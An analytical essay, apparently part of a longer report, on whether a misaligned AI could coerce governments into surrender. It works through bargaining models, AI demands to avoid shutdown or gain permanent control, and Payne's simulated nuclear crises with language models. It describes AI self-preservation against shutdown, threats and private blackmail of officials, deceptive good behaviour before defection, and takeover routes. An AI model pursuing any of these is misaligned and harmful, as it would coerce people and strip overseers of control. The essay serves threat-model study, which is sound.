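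Downes and Glaser list ten nuclear threats, and only the one to Japan accompanied a demand for a whole country's surrender. But the Potsdam Declaration did not threaten the Japanese people with destruction if they complied, and Byrnes's reply left some hope for the emperor. The case therefore can't show that a government would yield to a demand that offered it and its people no future.

A demand can also be ruinous for leaders but bearable for everyone else. Leaders who expect the victor to execute them, and who can shelter from the bombs, have little to gain by surrendering, even if that would save millions of others. Killing more civilians changes their decision only if they care about those deaths or fear the survivors. If the demand would destroy the population too, even leaders who put their people first have no reason to accept it.

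## Would a misaligned AI's strikes on populations make governments surrender?

No AI system has attacked a population to make a government give in. Any answer has to come from theory and analogies with human wars, so it is much less certain than the findings about bombing.

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be hostile to anyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry most that such a system would harm people as a by-product, for example by using up resources they need. That alone would not be coercion, because the AI would not be demanding anything from governments. If it did make a demand, a government's answer would depend heavily on what the demand was.

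### Three possible demands

An AI might demand only to keep running, which would mean the government putting off a planned shutdown for, say, a year. It might demand more computing power, which would mean handing over data centres or chips. Or it might demand permanent control, which would mean the government giving up its power to overrule the AI.

As before, a government should yield when C·(p − q) is greater than B·p(B), where p and q are the chances of a strike if it refuses and if it yields. For the first demand, B is the value of shutting the AI down and p(B) is the chance that the shutdown would succeed. Dividing both sides of the inequality by C, the cost of a strike, gives

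p − q > B·p(B) / C

The right-hand side is the amount by which yielding must reduce the risk of a strike. This table uses invented values and sets p(B) at 0.5 throughout:

| Demand | B | B·p(B) | p − q needed if C is 2,000 | p − q needed if C is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running for a year | 200 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| More computing power | 600 | 300 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Permanent control | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5 (impossible) | 0.5 |

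Suppose a government sees a 60 per cent chance of a strike if it refuses (p) and a 30 per cent chance if it yields (q), so that p − q is 0.3. It gives in to either of the first two demands and rejects permanent control, whether it faces the smaller or the larger threat. It would accept permanent control only if it put the chance of a strike after yielding below 10 per cent.

The value of q also depends on the demand. Giving the AI more computing power would probably make it more capable and harder to stop. If the government thought this would raise q from 0.3 to 0.65, p − q would be −0.05, and the threat would become a reason to refuse. The AI can also repeat its request for an extra year. A government that expects it to do so every year for ten years is giving up 1,000 instead of 100, and under the smaller threat it needs a p − q of 0.5 to justify complying.

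An AI with a believable threat might well win a small concession, particularly if humans could still shut it down later. Permanent control, which is what people usually mean by humanity surrendering to an AI, is far harder to win by threats.

### Why governments might refuse

Governments judge promises partly by past behaviour. An AI making its first threat would have no record of keeping its word to a state, and Rendall and colleagues cite recent evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain them. A government that made a deal with one copy of a system also could not easily tell whether the other copies, or a successor with different goals, would respect it. The British garrison at Fort William Henry had a similar problem when France's allies did not honour the surrender terms that France had agreed to.

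An AI could try to build trust by making small demands first. If it asked for a week's delay, got it and then did no harm, the government would have some reason to believe its next promise. This would help much less with a demand for permanent control, because an AI that planned to break its word later would also have good reason to behave well until then.

Surrender to an AI could also be irreversible. Denmark submitted to Germany in 1940 and was free again five years later because other countries had gone on fighting. If an AI controlled every country, nobody would be left outside to free them. Japan's leaders feared for the *kokutai*, but they were surrendering to governments whose conduct they knew something about. Still, destruction is irreversible too, so a government that was certain it would be destroyed if it refused, and saw a fair chance of surviving if it yielded, could reasonably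 choose to surrender.

Having many governments to threaten makes some of the AI's demands easier to win and others harder. To keep running, it may need only one country willing to host it. If each of ten governments has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agrees is 89 per cent. To control all ten countries, the AI needs every government to give in, and the chance of that on the same assumptions is about one in ten million. Real decisions would not be independent, since governments would watch each other and panic could spread. But a few governments with nuclear weapons and a strong will to resist could be enough to prevent a general surrender.

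An AI could also turn governments against each other. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggested that an AI could send its source code to foreign governments that had little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted would become the AI's ally without being threatened.

Finally, an AI might have no force that could occupy territory. Governments could announce their surrender and then quietly rebuild what they had promised to give up. The AI could punish them if it found out, but it would have to keep watching and threatening them. The lack of an occupying force would matter less if the AI ruled through officials already in office, as Germany did at first in Denmark. It would need no such force at all if it only wanted governments to leave it running.

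### Why past wars may be a poor guide

An AI might be able to threaten far more people than any bomber force could. Pape makes an exception for nuclear weapons on these grounds, and the last column of the table shows that a tenfold increase in the threatened harm would make every demand easier to win. But the harm is multiplied by p − q, so increasing it does not help an AI whose promises nobody believes.

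Bombing mostly hurts people who have no say in a surrender. An AI that could collect detailed private information might be able to threaten the decision-makers and their families individually and in secret, which no air force could do to ministers and generals in 1940. This seems to me a better reason to doubt that the historical record applies to an AI than the possibility that its attacks would be larger. It would matter most when the AI wanted a small favour, because one official can delay an inspection without telling anyone.

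One official cannot surrender a country, however. Leaders may also, like Suzuki, fear people on their own side who want to fight on. Colleagues can remove a minister once they learn somebody is threatening him. When the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader in 2026, his successor did not comply.

An AI might also be able to disable a country's defences, perhaps by interfering with the computers and communications its forces rely on. Governments would then have good reason to give in, but this would be denial rather than punishment. Suppose, in the example, that the government's chance of keeping its independence falls from 0.5 to 0.1. B·p(B) then drops from 10,000 to 2,000, and under the larger threat the p − q needed for permanent control falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the government that put p − q at 0.3 now surrenders. Doubling the threatened harm to 40,000 would also be enough,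 since the p − q needed would then be 0.25. But if 20,000 already stands for the loss of most of the population, the AI could not double the threatened harm.

This agrees with Pape's finding that militarily vulnerable target states usually gave in. Strikes on civilians might affect when a defenceless government surrendered, but they would not be the main reason it did.

### Would an AI want a surrender?

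An AI that could disable every country's defences might not bother to demand anything. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems would not have to be much cleverer than people to win by force. The computers needed to create the first human-level system could then run hundreds of millions of copies of it for about a year. He thought those copies could kill, enslave or confine everyone if they worked together against humanity. This is what Schelling called brute force, and an AI that used it would not need anyone to surrender.

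But even a very strong attacker may prefer that a government surrender, because fighting brings losses and a government that has surrendered can still give useful orders, as Japan's could in 1945. An AI might want governments to keep power stations staffed and chip factories supplied.

An AI that relied on human workers would disrupt its own supplies by attacking them. Bombing drove many Japanese workers out of the cities and kept others from their jobs. An AI that depended on a long chain of specialised suppliers would presumably suffer more from this disruption than an enemy air force, which was trying to stop the factories anyway.

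*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) builds an economic theory on this dependence. Thompson assumes a superintelligence that places no value on human welfare and wants goods that people produce, such as zinc. If people can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the AI trades with them. If it is too strong for that but has rivals, people can move to a rival's territory, so the AI leaves them part of their output to keep them from going. Without rivals, the AI can either take everything, after which people have little reason to produce much, or tax them every year and leave them enough to keep working.

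Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, T the yearly tax, and δ the weight it gives to next year's income compared with this year's. It prefers to tax if

δ·(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI would tax rather than take everything only if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI that values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's would tax, and one that values it at 50 per cent would take everything.

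In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Unless it pays for more in advance, people can produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects its developers to shut it down next month, or to replace it with a newer model, has reason to take what it can now. A threat of shutdown could therefore make a dependent AI more dangerous.

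A patient AI might also attack some people to tax the rest. If destroying one town cost it 1 per cent of its future income and frightened everyone else into paying, then under the formula for theft and taxation it would have no reason to refrain. Exterminating people is a bad strategy for an AI that depends on their work, but such an AI could still use the kind of limited raid that Schelling described in the war against the Comanches.

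The protection disappears if machines can do all the work. Thompson argues, however, that people would still be useful even if the AI were better at everything, because its time would be worth more on harder tasks. This holds only while a worker's output is worth more to the AI than the land and energy needed to keep that person alive. Thompson suggests that if an AI doesn't need human inputs, people could pay it to do less harm, as residents might pay a factory to pollute less, though it is difficult to see what they would pay with.

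Punishing a population to make its government surrender therefore makes most sense for an AI of middling strength, one that can hurt people badly but can't take what it wants by force, and that wants something governments can provide. If an AI's abilities were growing quickly, it might be in this position only briefly.

### Bargaining between AI and humanity

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, studies roughly this middle range in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He leaves out AI systems that are dramatically stronger than people, since explaining such a one-sided conflict doesn't require a theory of strategy. For systems of about human strength, he borrows a standard model that treats war as a lottery in which both sides lose something by fighting.

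Let w be the AI's chance of winning and d the share of the disputed resources that a war would destroy. The winner takes whatever is left. On average the AI gets w·(1 − d) by fighting, and humanity gets (1 − w)·(1 − d). Both sides prefer a peaceful division if the AI's share lies between

w·(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − w)·(1 − d)

If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, both would prefer a deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% of the resources to fighting. Such a deal always exists, because war always destroys something. Goldstein then gives three reasons why AI and humanity might fight anyway.

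The first is that they may disagree about who would win. If each side puts its own chance at 70 per cent, each demands at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so together they demand at least 1.12 times what there is to divide. Human enemies can study each other's past wars and weapons, but nobody has fought a war against an AI, and a high benchmark score can't be converted into a chance of victory. Goldstein also expects many people to assume that an AI could only ever be a docile servant, and so to put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent.

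The second is that the AI's power may grow. Suppose the resources yield 1 unit a year for ten years. If humanity fights now with an even chance of winning, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 units. If it waits a year, the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent. The AI can then expect 0.72 a year from fighting, so it has no reason to leave humanity more than 0.28. Even if the AI gave up everything in the first year, humanity would get at most 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52. Humanity therefore does better by fighting now, although both sides would do better with a deal that each was sure to keep.

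Meeting two of the three demands, for extra computing power and the removal of its off-switch, would strengthen the AI. Goldstein thinks compromise on such matters is unusually difficult because any concession changes how strong each side will be in the next round of bargaining.

Rendall and colleagues describe how people may worry that the AI is about to gain the upper hand, while the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Each side then has a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

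Goldstein's third reason is the most relevant to strikes on populations. Schelling observed that armies limit their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These limits last partly because each side can retaliate in kind if the other violates them. An AI may have no civilians or cities to threaten, in which case people could not protect theirs by threatening retaliation in kind.

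He illustrates this with a simple game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same, and two such different opponents might struggle to be that confident.

People could still threaten the chips, electricity and data centres that an AI needs. But as Goldstein notes, some data centres may be inside cities, so attacking them could kill the people the threat was meant to protect.

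This account treats humanity as a single player with one estimate of its chances, but roughly 190 governments are unlikely to behave that way. If Goldstein is right about the obstacles, though, they are also reasons to doubt that governments would give in. A government that overrates its chances, or thinks yielding will only bring a larger demand later, will refuse terms it might otherwise accept.

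### How good a settlement could people get?

Some people who take misalignment seriously are still hopeful about negotiation. They point out that human rivals usually settle because fighting would leave both sides worse off, and they expect a rational AI to see this too. The AI could also show people how strong it was, which would remove much of the disagreement about who would win. Sceptics accept that a deal might be possible but doubt that people would like the terms.

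The same bargaining model shows what worries them. The AI will never accept less than it could get by fighting, so the most that humanity can keep is 1 − w·(1 − d):

| AI's chance of winning (w) | Share destroyed by war (d) | Most that humanity can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2% |

Farming alone takes up about a third of the world's land, so 2 per cent of today's resources would not feed everyone. Optimists reply that an economy run by advanced AI could grow so fast that a tiny share of it would be plenty. That may be true eventually, but the early period would be difficult, because land and energy would still be scarce and the AI would have the most to gain by using them for its own growth.

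People could improve their terms by making a war more damaging to the AI, for example by being able to destroy equipment it wanted. In the last row, if war would destroy 30 per cent of the resources instead of 1 per cent, humanity could keep up to 31 per cent. But the threat would have to be believable, and carrying it out might hurt people as much as the AI. A negotiated settlement with a very strong AI could still look much like a surrender, so even if the optimists are right that the AI would bargain, people might be no safer.

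### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the closest thing to an experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the early Cold War United States and Soviet Union. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

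On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Small random accidents sometimes turned a nuclear-level action into a more extreme one.

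At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, the models escalated to strategic threats, which meant targeting major cities and demanding surrender. Full nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's lower-level actions.

No model ever surrendered. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to unconditional withdrawal, and the models chose none of them. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9 per cent of choices). Payne's conclusion that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal is a little too strong, because a side that has gained ground and then returns to its pre-crisis positions has withdrawn.

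The paper that Payne (2026) summarises for general readers in *Shall we play a game?* gives two rates at which opponents backed off after tactical nuclear use, 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in another. The summary puts the rate at 25 per cent, but in the paper that figure covers all 268 nuclear-level actions, which evidently include signals and threats. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" were followed by de-escalation on the next turn slightly more often, in 77 of 285 cases (27 per cent), though some of those opponents might have eased off anyway.

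The game's rules seem to help explain why the models refused to concede. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won. A model that conceded therefore lost territory automatically. Threats against cities also counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one.

The instructions also discouraged yielding. In one scenario, the models were told that defeat would mean the imprisonment or execution of their leadership and the subjugation of their people. In another, they were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Yielding in such a crisis brings little or no safety, so p − q is close to zero and a human government might refuse too. The games never tested whether a model would make a small concession in return for a promise it had reason to trust.

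GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that Claude and Gemini typically discussed nuclear use "in purely instrumental terms", whereas GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. These differences between models are tentative, as Payne acknowledges, because there were only 21 games. All three companies have since released newer systems.

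Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, two specialists in wargames, object to how commentators have used such results. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure. When language models play both sides, researchers learn about the models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Panda and Reddie credit Payne with being more careful about this than headline writers were.

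Panda and Reddie are not surprised that the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy, by Schelling and others, are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to de-escalate a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would learn the public version. They offer this as a plausible explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by training a model on a different mix of texts.

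Their main criticism rules out using Payne's games to predict whether a human government would surrender to an AI, because no human government took part. The games show only how those three models played under those rules. They do bear a little on how an AI might behave as the attacker, since the models readily threatened cities to get their way, even though their threats seldom worked. But the models did so because their instructions had cast them as national leaders in a crisis, which is different from an AI adopting such a strategy for goals of its own.

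A more useful experiment would have an AI make the threats and experienced officials decide how to respond. It would vary the size of the demand and whether the AI had kept its earlier promises, because under the theory both should affect whether a government surrenders.
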